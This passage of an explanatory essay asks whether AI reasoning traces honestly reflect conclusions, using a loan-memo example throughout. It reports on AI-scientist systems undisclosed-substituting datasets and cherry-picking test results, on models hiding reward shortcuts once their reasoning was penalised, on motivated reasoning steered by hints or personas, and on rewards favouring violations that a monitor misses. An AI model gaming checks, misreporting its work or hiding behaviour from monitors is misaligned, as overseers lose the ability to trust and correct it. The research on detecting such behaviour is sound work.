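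Cao and colleagues tested the scores with a hypothetical portfolio, buying the 20% of shares with the highest scores and betting against the 20% with the lowest.

| Period | Monthly return, purpose stated | Monthly return, purpose not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's knowledge ends (October 2023) | 1.55% | 1.07% |
| After | 2.27% | 2.24% |

Stating the purpose improved the results only for the period the model could have learned about in training. If the extra sentence had made the model better at reading earnings calls, the improvement should have continued after that period. It more likely came from what the model had learned in training about events that followed the calls.

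A reasoning trace from GPT-5 shows how this might happen. The researchers asked GPT-5 to score the sentiment of First Republic Bank's call in April 2023, just before US regulators seized the bank on 1 May. When the prompt stated the purpose of the score, the trace mentioned the coming failure and the score was −0.55. When the prompt left the purpose out, the trace kept to the contents of the call and the score was 0.3. A reader who saw only the −0.55 and a paragraph about deposit outflows would find nothing inconsistent. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so the portfolio results are stronger evidence.

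Removing the extra sentence may not be enough. A general question earlier in the conversation about whether sentiment scores predict share returns had about as large an effect as stating the purpose outright in the prompt. Telling the model to audit its own answer for hindsight reduced the effect by only about 45%.

This bias favours useful answers over positive ones, and it could mislead a lender that tests a model on old loans. If the model is told that the lender wants to predict defaults, it may use information from its training data about which borrowers failed. Its memos would then look more accurate in the test than they would be for new borrowers.

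### A verdict already in the source

The documents a model reads may already contain a recommendation. For the 8,868 analyst reports in Hu and Zhao's *Fin-Bias*, GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 94.6% of the time when it could see the analyst's rating and 87.4% when it couldn't. The difference is modest, perhaps because the rest of the report usually makes the analyst's opinion clear.

In a stronger test, Hu and Zhao replaced the analyst's rating with a different one, and GPT-5 matched the false rating 33.5% of the time. When shown no rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so it could have matched the false rating by coincidence at most that often. The false rating therefore changed roughly a fifth of GPT-5's ratings. The models tested matched the false rating between 11% and 60% of the time.

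Following the analysts didn't help GPT-5 predict share returns. Its ratings were right 33.0% of the time with the real rating visible and 33.6% without it, about as often as random guesses among three options. The analysts rated 72% of the shares "bullish" (likely to rise) and only 0.3% "bearish" (likely to fall), so a model that follows them will also give mostly optimistic ratings.

A loan memo could become biased in this way if the model reads last year's approval before it assesses this year's accounts. Hu and Zhao asked the models to explain their ratings but didn't report whether the explanations matched the ratings, so their study can't show how many of the altered ratings would have produced a visible mismatch.

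### Real ambiguity and assigned beliefs

The same data may support opposite conclusions, so a disagreement between two analyses doesn't prove that either is biased. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, including some by agents with no stated belief. About 71% found that immigration lowered support for welfare, and nearly all the rest found that it raised support. A pro-immigration agent could therefore report a main finding that a neutral agent would also have chosen, and a reviewer would have no grounds for rejecting it.

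But ambiguity can't explain why the findings matched the personas. If the agents had chosen among reasonable methods without regard to their assigned beliefs, the two groups would have had similar average results. The bias is in how the agents chose their methods, so it is hard to call any single report biased, even when the process that produced it clearly was. People can see the bias only by comparing many analyses or looking at the results an agent left out.

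A second objection is that the researchers openly assigned each persona its beliefs, so an agent that argues for them may be following instructions, like a debater assigned a side, rather than acting on a hidden motive. The persona experiments therefore don't show that models have their own preferences about immigration or Coca-Cola shares.

The objection has less force against the other results. Asaad and colleagues explicitly told the models not to let the persona affect the evidence score, so a model whose score changed with the persona wasn't following its instructions. Cao and colleagues assigned no belief, and a passing question still changed the scores.

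It may not matter much to a lender whether the model has a preference or is only being compliant. If the prompt includes a line saying that the relationship manager expects approval, either could lead the model to reclassify $5m of costs. Either way, the credit officer, who doesn't see the prompt, would receive the same consistent memo with a debt ratio of 3.5.

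## What do repeated runs, work records and model internals add?

A credit officer can reread the adjusted loan memo, with its debt ratio of exactly 3.5, and still not learn whether it is biased. The lender can also ask the model the question in a different form, have other agents analyse the same borrower, read the logs of the model's work or, with some models, examine the activations inside the network. Asking the question again takes one extra request, while examining activations requires access to the model itself.

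### Asking the question in reverse

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each separately so the model couldn't see its other answer. Unless X and Y are equal, one answer must be yes and the other no. But models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time.

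The researchers used nearly 5,000 pairs of questions and asked each question several times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's answers systematically leaned the wrong way, so an occasional error didn't qualify.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
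| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These models are all more than a year old, and the best of them already failed on only about two pairs.

The preliminary explanation is that models lean towards "yes" or "no" on certain kinds of question and then find facts to fit. This is a bias towards a word rather than a conclusion. Suppose a lender asks a model whether it should approve a loan and, separately, whether it should decline it. A model that tends to say yes will answer yes to both and contradict itself, but a model that favours approval will answer yes to the first and no to the second, which is consistent. Reversing the question takes little effort, but it can't detect a bias towards a conclusion, which is the kind that worries a lender most.

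### Forecasts that don't add up

A loan decision depends on a forecast about the borrower, which nobody can check until the date arrives. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking whether a model's answers to related questions obey rules that must hold whatever the correct answers turn out to be. In one test, GPT-4 predicted sports records that got worse over time, which is impossible. In another, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. The equivalent for a loan memo would be a model that declines a borrower with $105m of debt and approves the same borrower with $112m.

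Probabilities give the clearest rules. Suppose a lender asks a model for the chance that a borrower's debt ratio will be above 3.5 next year, and the answer is 45%. In a separate conversation, it asks for the chance that the ratio will be 3.5 or lower, and the answer is 70%. One of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%:

*0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15*

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures such violations by how much a trader could earn from them. Suppose the model would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ratio is above 3.5, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. A trader could sell it both tickets for $1.15, pay out $1 whatever the ratio is, and keep 15 cents.

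At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, although the sum doesn't show which. Paleka and colleagues also compared forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

This seems to conflict with Mancoridis and Hitzig's finding that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes. But they tested whether a model agrees with its own earlier text, which it can do by making the same mistake twice. Satisfying the rules of probability across many related questions is harder to do by accident, though it is still possible without any skill. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never violates the rule in the example, but it gives the lender no useful information. A forecaster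 that underestimates every borrower's risk by ten percentage points, and overestimates the chance of repayment by the same amount, would also pass.

### One result among many analyses

Running many analyses of the same data can expose a choice of method that no single report would. After their experiment with opposed personas, Miao and colleagues proposed a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses would have given. They call it the m-value, short for "multiverse value". If *t* is the reported result, then:

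*m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share of analyses with results ≥ t)*

The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values. Unlike a p-value, which concerns the results that the same method might have produced from other samples of data, an m-value concerns the results that other methods would have produced from the same data.

Researchers rarely record the analyses they try and discard, so Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate such alternatives in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes several personas, some with opposing beliefs and one with none. Several agents then analyse the data under each persona and log every statistical model they fit. Other agents repair errors and discard analyses with serious flaws. The remaining results form the reference set. For the immigration question, 60 runs costing about $100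 in total produced more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained after review.

A lender could apply the same idea to the debt ratio. Suppose agents calculate the borrower's ratio in 200 acceptable ways, which differ in the costs they treat as one-off and in whether they subtract cash from debt. Only four of the 200 give a ratio of 3.5 or lower:

*m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04*

The memo's ratio is therefore unusually favourable. With 200 independent analyses, the standard error of this m-value is about 0.02, so the lender shouldn't give much weight to whether it falls just above or just below 0.05. The real uncertainty would be larger, because analyses by the same agent tend to resemble each other.

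Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the reference set, 5% of the m-values would have been below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the teams' statistically significant analyses, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant analyses.

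Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it has other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. The comparison also used z-statistics, and an AI agent had repaired the standard errors behind the agents' figures but not those behind the human teams'. Some human results may therefore look extreme because a team underestimated its uncertainty rather than because it reported selectively. Finally, the 42 teams produced 897 analyses, about 21 each, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

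An extreme result can also be correct. Suppose a note in the borrower's accounts explains that the $5m reorganisation will not recur, and only the agent that wrote the memo read it. The other agents would leave the cost in, so the correct ratio would look like an outlier. The m-value measures only how unusual a result is. Conversely, if every agent treats doubtful costs as one-off because its training data is full of such adjustments, a biased ratio will have an ordinary m-value.

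The reference set also depends on which agents generate it. Two-thirds of the agents in the immigration study had an assigned belief, which probably widened the range of results and made the human analyses look less extreme. The choice of model mattered less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93% of the decisions about whether a human analysis fell below 0.05 stayed the same.

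An existing reference set can support a quicker check. A classifier given a description of an analysis's methods predicted whether the analysis would find a positive or negative effect, with an AUC of 0.92. A reviewer could use such a classifier to see whether an analyst's choices all pushed the result in the same direction, before looking at the result itself.

### What an auditor misses without the logs

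If the original agent kept a record of its work, an auditor can look for the discarded analyses directly. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) measured how much such records help. The study examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The systems had to predict whether sequences of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

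Some of the problems were nearly impossible to see in the finished papers. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a valid method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. The code showed that it had used a smaller or synthetic dataset instead of the full one the researchers supplied, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

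Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue and report. A researcher should choose using training and validation data and save the test data for a final evaluation, because picking the best of many test scores favors lucky results. They gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the candidates' test scores and left everything else unchanged. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results. Afterward, that candidate had the best test score, and the system chose it 49% of the time. A paper about the chosen experiment wouldn't mention the other four.

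Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could catch such problems when given either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Half of the cases contained a problem, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had reported somewhat lower figures, 51.4% and 74.0%, in a preprint with the same title. The preprint also lists hit rates and false alarm rates for each problem.

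| Problem | Paper alone: hits / false alarms | With logs and code: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable tests | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misusing performance measures | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Average | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it flagged flawed and sound work about equally often, so its flags were almost uninformative. Adding the logs and code made the flags informative but not conclusive. If one paper in ten were flawed, these average rates would mean that about 22% of the papers flagged using the logs and code were flawed, compared with 11% of those flagged from the text alone.

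The test may also overstate how useful logs are. Training on test data and misuse of measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. They planted training on test data in both the code and the logs, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of it. They also gave the auditor detection rules written for each problem. An auditor would probably do worse when looking for an unfamiliar bias in carelessly kept logs. On the other hand, the preprint's auditor was an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current models are much more capable.

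A language model can read logs at little cost, but only if the lender has saved them. For a loan memo, the lender would need to keep the prompt, the documents the model opened, each version of the EBITDA calculation and any abandoned drafts. If the log shows that the model calculated a ratio of 4.2 and then worked out that it needed another $5m of EBITDA, the memo was written backwards from its conclusion. A log with only the final calculation can't rule this out, because the model may have worked out the target without writing it down.

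### When records are missing

Agents often change their plans as they work, and the final claim may no longer describe what they did. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "claim drift" as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. If the agent revises its plan and updates the claim to match, there is no drift. The paper's research system, XCIENTIST, links each idea to the passages that inspired it, the code that implements it and the experiments that test it.

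These links can reveal when the work departs from the task. In one project, the task was to improve an existing traffic forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first attempt replaced the model and performed worse. If it had performed better, a report crediting the gain to the corrections would have been wrong, even if every number was accurate. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

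Wang and colleagues audited the claims that XCIENTIST and three other systems made on three research tasks. For each claim, the auditor asked up to three questions: whether the cited source says what the system attributes to it, whether the code matches the described method, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. Each answer could be yes, no or impossible to tell from the records.

The study's main measure, the audit claim drift rate, adds the last two answers together:

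*audit claim drift rate = (mismatches + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked*

This makes some of the results look worse than they are. In one task, InternAgent-1.5's rate for mismatches between its code and its described method was 100% because all 16 claims were unverifiable, though the audit found no actual mismatches. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% and were lower than the other systems' in every comparison, mostly because it kept better records.

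A second audit is more informative about actual mismatches. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the 198 checks that the first audit couldn't resolve. The last column of the table gives the total number of mismatches from both audits.

| System | Checks | Mismatches at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 (1%) |
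| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 (14%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 (19%) |

Of the 198 unresolved checks, 135 turned out to be supported, 35 were mismatches and 28 remained unresolved. A reviewer who treated every missing record as a mismatch would have been wrong at least two-thirds of the time, much as the provenance checker's uncertified numbers were more often right than wrong. But 18% of the checks with missing records were mismatches, far more than the roughly 2% the first audit had found among all checks, so a missing record is a reason to look further.

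Human reviewers then examined 20 selected checks and kept the automated label for 14. They changed five labels from "unverifiable" to "supported" after finding more records, and removed one mismatch label after clarifying what the claim meant.

XCIENTIST's advantage is hard to interpret because its developers ran the comparison, each system made different claims, and the audit didn't cover repeated runs. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether the mismatches favoured the systems' own methods. Claim drift can result from ordinary carelessness, and an agent with complete records can still choose its methods to reach a preferred answer.

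### Comparing answers with and without a hint

When a lender suspects that something in the prompt is influencing the model, the most direct test is to remove it and run the model again. Suppose a model recommends approval in nine of ten runs when the prompt says that the relationship manager expects approval, and in three of ten runs when it doesn't. If that statement had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The test takes 20 runs and doesn't require anyone to judge the memo's reasoning.

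Mirtaheri and Belkin used this kind of comparison to label examples of motivated reasoning, then tested whether they could detect it from the model's activations without a second run. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). The hints attributed an answer to an expert, presented it as the model's own earlier answer, or placed it in a hidden-looking label in the prompt.

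A case counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it had already chosen that answer, and resistant if it ignored the hint. The models rarely switched to an answer that nobody had hinted at, which suggests that few of the motivated cases were random switches. Hints presented as the model's own earlier answer had the strongest effect. Models also followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, so a judgement such as whether a borrower has "strong momentum" may be easier to sway than a ratio.

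The researchers then trained probes, which are classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations. They tested the probes on new questions, using only cases where the reasoning trace didn't mention the hint. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of how the hint worked, and used it to judge whether the answer would have been different without the hint.

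Before a model had written any of its reasoning, the probes could distinguish cases where that reasoning would be motivated from all the others, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. This is well above guessing (0.5), but the probes would still produce many false alarms.

The harder task is to separate motivated cases from aligned ones, where the model gives the hinted answer with or without the hint. On this task, probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano after reading all of it. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

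Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which answer the prompt had hinted at, using activations from the end of the trace. For Qwen and Gemma, the probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. In one set of Qwen's traces, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell almost to the level of guessing in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The model may return to the hint as it settles on an answer. However, the probes could also identify the hint when the model didn't follow it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't prove that it influenced the answer.

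The comparison with GPT-5-nano isn't a fair test of reading traces in general, because it is a small model and a stronger reader might notice more. The comparison also left out traces that mentioned the hint, which are the easiest cases for a reader.

A lender also can't see the activations of most commercial models, so only the developer could run a probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested their probes on explicit hints in multiple-choice questions, with a few thousand labelled examples. A probe would be most valuable for detecting an influence that nobody has noticed, such as a tendency to approve loans that comes from the model's training. They did not test whether their probes can do this.

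## What does training do to consistency?

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach many models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, because a program can easily compare an answer with a key but can't easily grade an argument. A model can therefore learn to give right answers without learning to write reasoning that leads to them.

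### How an answer-only reward works

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes a group of responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average:

*advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards*

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four short analyses of the loan, and each earns 1 point if it reaches the correct verdict, "decline", and 0 otherwise. If two are correct, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

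| Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt is over the ceiling, so decline | Decline | 1 | +1 |
| Debt is over the ceiling, so decline | Approve | 0 | −1 |
| Momentum is strong, so approve | Decline | 1 | +1 |
| Momentum is strong, so approve | Approve | 0 | −1 |

The advantage applies to the whole response, so training discourages the sound reasoning in the second row and encourages the faulty reasoning in the third. Sound reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning, so training still tends to reinforce it overall. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning and the verdict agree.

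Both kinds of contradiction occur in practice. Huang and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about videos. On one benchmark, 18.4% of its responses combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and 2.5% combined faulty reasoning with a right answer.

### How much contradictions increase

The largest measured increase in inconsistency was on legal questions. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination, with a reward based only on the final answer. Accuracy doubled from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. Much of that rise came from responses whose reasoning accepted several options but whose final answer included only some of them. On medical questions, consistency fell less, from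 88.7% to 81.3%.

Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect. After answer-only training, agreement between trace and answer fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on video questions and from 85.2% to 81.3% on maths questions with images. Nearly 18% of the video responses were already inconsistent before this training, which added less than three percentage points.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on questions about images and had GPT-5 judge whether their traces matched their answers. Contradictions persisted throughout training and often became more common. By the end, 8–16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses were inconsistent, depending on the test. The smallest model's rate reached 100% on one set of puzzles, but the judge also counted traces that reached no conclusion as inconsistent. When a trace and its answer disagreed, the answer was more often correct, the reverse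 of the pattern in the video model.

Answer-only rewards don't always have this effect. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained four small models to judge whether an image supported a message such as "Make coffee at home". After training with an answer-only reward, the models' decisions matched their stated reasons about two percentage points more often. The reward applied only to the words of the answer, so it didn't directly reinforce faulty reasoning. None of the models trained in these four studies had more than about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading commercial models is unknown.

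### A contradiction with no preferred conclusion

A model rewarded only for its final answer can contradict itself without favouring any particular conclusion, because its training never required the reasoning to match the answer. Its reasoning trace may look just like the switched-answer traces from the bias experiments, in which a hint caused the reversal.

This makes a contradiction weaker evidence of bias. In the earlier example where 10% of reports were biased, a flagged report had a 25% chance of being biased. Suppose answer-only training also introduces contradictions into 20% of all reports, whether or not they are biased. The hit rate rises from 30% to 44% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 28%:

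*P(biased | flag) = (0.10 × 0.44) / (0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.28) ≈ 15%*

The same kind of training might also produce motivated reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, the penalty is 30, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. If breaking the rule guarantees success, the agent can expect 10 − 3 = 7 points from doing so. If it succeeds only half the time when it follows the rule, it can expect 5, so training favours the violation.

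Baum argues that rewards can favour motivated reasoning in a similar way, even when they don't evaluate the reasoning. An agent that finds an excuse to break the rule will earn more than one that takes the rule seriously. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, but it means that a mismatch caused by rewarding only the answer can still reflect bias. If a lender rewarded a model whenever a relationship manager accepted its memo, the model could well learn to argue for approval.

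### Rewarding agreement

Researchers have tried to reduce contradictions by adding a reward for consistency. Huang and colleagues' version uses the option-shuffling test during training. The model picks an answer twice from the same reasoning, before and after the shuffle, and the two answers determine a bonus, which the program adds to the usual reward for a correct answer:

| The two answers | Bonus |
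|---|---|
| Same, both right | 1 |
| Different, one right | 0.9 |
| Same, both wrong | 0.3 |
| Different, both wrong | 0 |

The model was more accurate on video questions with the bonus for agreeing on a wrong answer than without it (65.6% against 64.3%), but a bonus of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 62.9%. If a similar scheme were applied to loan memos, the model would get a small bonus for a wrong approval as long as its argument led it to approve again.

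Cao, Lu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on about 90,000 examples that GPT-5 had labelled. The classifier reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then estimates the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. That probability becomes the consistency reward. The researchers calculate separate advantages for correctness and consistency, then combine them:

*total advantage = α × (advantage for correctness) + β × (advantage for consistency)*

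In most of the reported settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 1 and β was 0.5. Late in training, most responses in a group may have the same answer, so differences in consistency would dominate if the program added the rewards before comparing responses. The classifier was right on 97% of the puzzle examples it hadn't seen, but only 81% of the maths examples.

Lin and colleagues train a model in two stages. The first uses 500 questions and rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer is right. In the second, a separate 7-billion-parameter model reads the reasoning and lists the options that the reasoning supports. The model being trained loses reward if that list is unclear or differs from its final answer, and earns reward for selecting exactly the right options. Lin and colleagues also break easy questions into separate statements and recombine them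 into harder ones, so their accuracy results don't come from the consistency reward alone.

The table compares each method with answer-only training. The results for Cao, Lu and colleagues are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Study and test | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, video | 79.7% → 82.8% | 60.8% → 65.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, maths | 81.3% → 87.5% | 70.4% → 71.5% |
| Cao, Lu and colleagues, maths | 90.1% → 93.5% | 67.9% → 69.3% |
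| Cao, Lu and colleagues, puzzles | 83.7% → 96.6% | 76.1% → 76.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, law | 69.3% → 94.1% | 58.5% → 56.4% |
| Lin and colleagues, medicine | 81.3% → 89.5% | 63.6% → 66.2% |

Agreement improved in every row, while accuracy typically changed by a point or two. Lin and colleagues report a gain of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy, but they count an answer as accurate only if it is both right and consistent. Ordinary accuracy averaged 61.3% across law and medicine, compared with 61.1% with the answer-only reward.

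### Better reasoning or a better-fitting rationale?

If a model's reasoning points to one answer but the model gives another, rewarding consistency can teach it to reason better or to write a rationale that fits the answer it would have given anyway. A checker that only compares the reasoning with the answer will reward both.

Cao, Lu and colleagues' puzzle results are compatible with either explanation.

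| Response | Answer-only reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, consistent trace | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Right answer, inconsistent trace | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answer, consistent trace | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Wrong answer, inconsistent trace | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The share of answers that were right but had inconsistent reasoning traces fell by ten percentage points, while the share that were right and had consistent traces rose by eleven. The model was right about as often as before, but its reasoning matched its answers more often. These totals can't show whether the reasoning had started to produce the answers.

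In one of the study's examples, consistency training seems mainly to have made the model's rationale fit its answer better. The model had to decide whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. Before training, it wrote that the cone looked smaller and the trailer was further back in the scene, concluded that the trailer was closer, and then correctly answered "traffic cone". After training, it made the same two observations but concluded that the cone's "size and position" suggested it was closer. Cao, Lu and colleagues present the new trace as an improvement, and it no longer contradicts the answer. But while the objects' positions support that answer, the cone's small size doesn't.

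Stronger pressure for consistency can reduce accuracy. When the researchers added the two rewards together before comparing responses, contradictions fell to about 0.5% on one maths test and on the puzzles. But accuracy was lower on all five tests than when they calculated a separate advantage for each reward, and lower on three of the tests than with no consistency reward.

Lin and colleagues saw the model game the reward more directly. Without the first stage of training, it wrote much shorter, more superficial reasoning and discussed the options separately less often, even on questions that needed detailed analysis. Vague reasoning contains fewer claims that the checker can flag. Reasoning quality also fell when they used a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which caught only 40% of contradictions, compared with 94% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The full method avoided most of this, and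 legal and medical experts rated its responses slightly higher for correctness than those from answer-only training (3.5 against 3.3 out of 5).

### Google's accidental penalty

A training accident at Google shows how penalising a model's written reasoning can hide a behaviour without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning trace. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

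Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the model used words related to shortcuts 61% less, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start of training and 63.6% at the end.

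Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The incident concerned shortcuts, not the consistency of reports. A consistency reward creates a different pressure because it doesn't penalise candour. A model that writes "the manager wants approval, so approve" is fully consistent and would earn the full reward. But both kinds of training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour.

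### Companies that write for software

Accounting researchers have seen a similar change in company reports. Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative financial words in 2011, and investors' software could then use it to score company filings. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies changed their wording in response. They estimated how much of each company's readership was software from the number of machine downloads of its filings and from whether its investors used AI. They then compared how tone changed at companies with many and few machine readers:

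*effect = (change at companies with many machine readers) − (change at companies with few)*

After the list appeared, measured negativity fell more at companies with many machine readers than at those with few. This comparison removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. In an earlier version of the study, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) also compared words on the new list with words that only dictionaries for human readers class as negative. Companies avoided the words that software would count against them, whereas a general improvement in business would more likely have reduced both kinds.

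The effect was stronger at companies that had more to gain, such as those that needed outside finance, and at companies where managing tone had fewer drawbacks, such as those less likely to be sued. The researchers found a similar response after 2018, when the language model BERT became available and gave investors another way to measure tone. In the 2020 version, they also report that speech-analysis software rated managers as more positive and excited at companies with many machine readers.

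Abnormal tone relies on the same kind of word count, so it may become less informative as companies learn which words to avoid. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Cao, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that writing for software may spread information more effectively but could also lead to manipulation. A company has to notice the software and decide to change its wording, whereas a consistency reward changes a model's writing directly, and the developer can apply it to millions of responses.

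### Is a consistent answer still informative?

Consistency training helps readers. A credit officer can follow a memo more easily if its argument supports its recommendation, and can find a faulty premise without first working out which part of the memo to believe. In Lin and colleagues' legal test, the share of answers that were both right and consistent rose from 45.0% to 54.4%.

Their results also show what happens to consistency as a sign of accuracy. The table uses their counts for 2,114 legal questions.

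| | Answer-only reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a contradiction | 41.6% | 8.9% |
| Right answers with a contradiction | 23.1% | 3.5% |
| Chance that any answer is wrong | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Chance that a consistent answer is wrong | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| Chance that a contradictory answer is wrong | 56.2% | 66.1% |

With the answer-only reward, a consistent answer was noticeably less likely to be wrong than the average answer, but with the consistency reward it was hardly less likely. The few contradictions that remained were, if anything, better evidence of an error, but they appeared in only 82 of the 922 wrong answers, compared with 365 of 878 with the answer-only reward. A reviewer should therefore still take a contradiction seriously, but has less reason to be reassured when there isn't one.

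These results are about mistakes, not biases. Lee and colleagues' study of persuasive images comes closer to testing whether training for consistent reasoning makes it more faithful. They trained models on explanations that larger models had written to support the correct label. The trained models' decisions matched their stated reasons about nine percentage points more often than the untrained models' decisions did. The researchers also edited each image to weaken the evidence the model had cited, and checked whether the model became less confident in its decision. On average, the untrained models lost confidence most often, which suggests that the trained models' decisions depended somewhat less on their stated reasons.

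The drop was notable in only one of the four models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training explanations mentioned many visual details, including some that mattered little to the decision. Human reviewers judged that only about 75% of the edits had changed the images as intended. The models learned from written examples instead of a consistency reward, so the study doesn't directly test the methods in the other three papers.

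No published study appears to have tested whether rewarding a model for consistency makes contradictions less useful for detecting bias. A researcher could train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, then ask both to write loan memos, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the relationship manager expects approval. If the reward reduced contradictions but the line shifted both copies' verdicts equally, the reward would have made the bias harder to detect from contradictions without reducing it.

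A lender could cause the same problem without training a model, by automatically rejecting any memo with a mismatch and having the model write another until one passes. Every memo that reaches the credit officer would then be consistent, including those in which the model looked for $5m of one-off costs to justify an approval.
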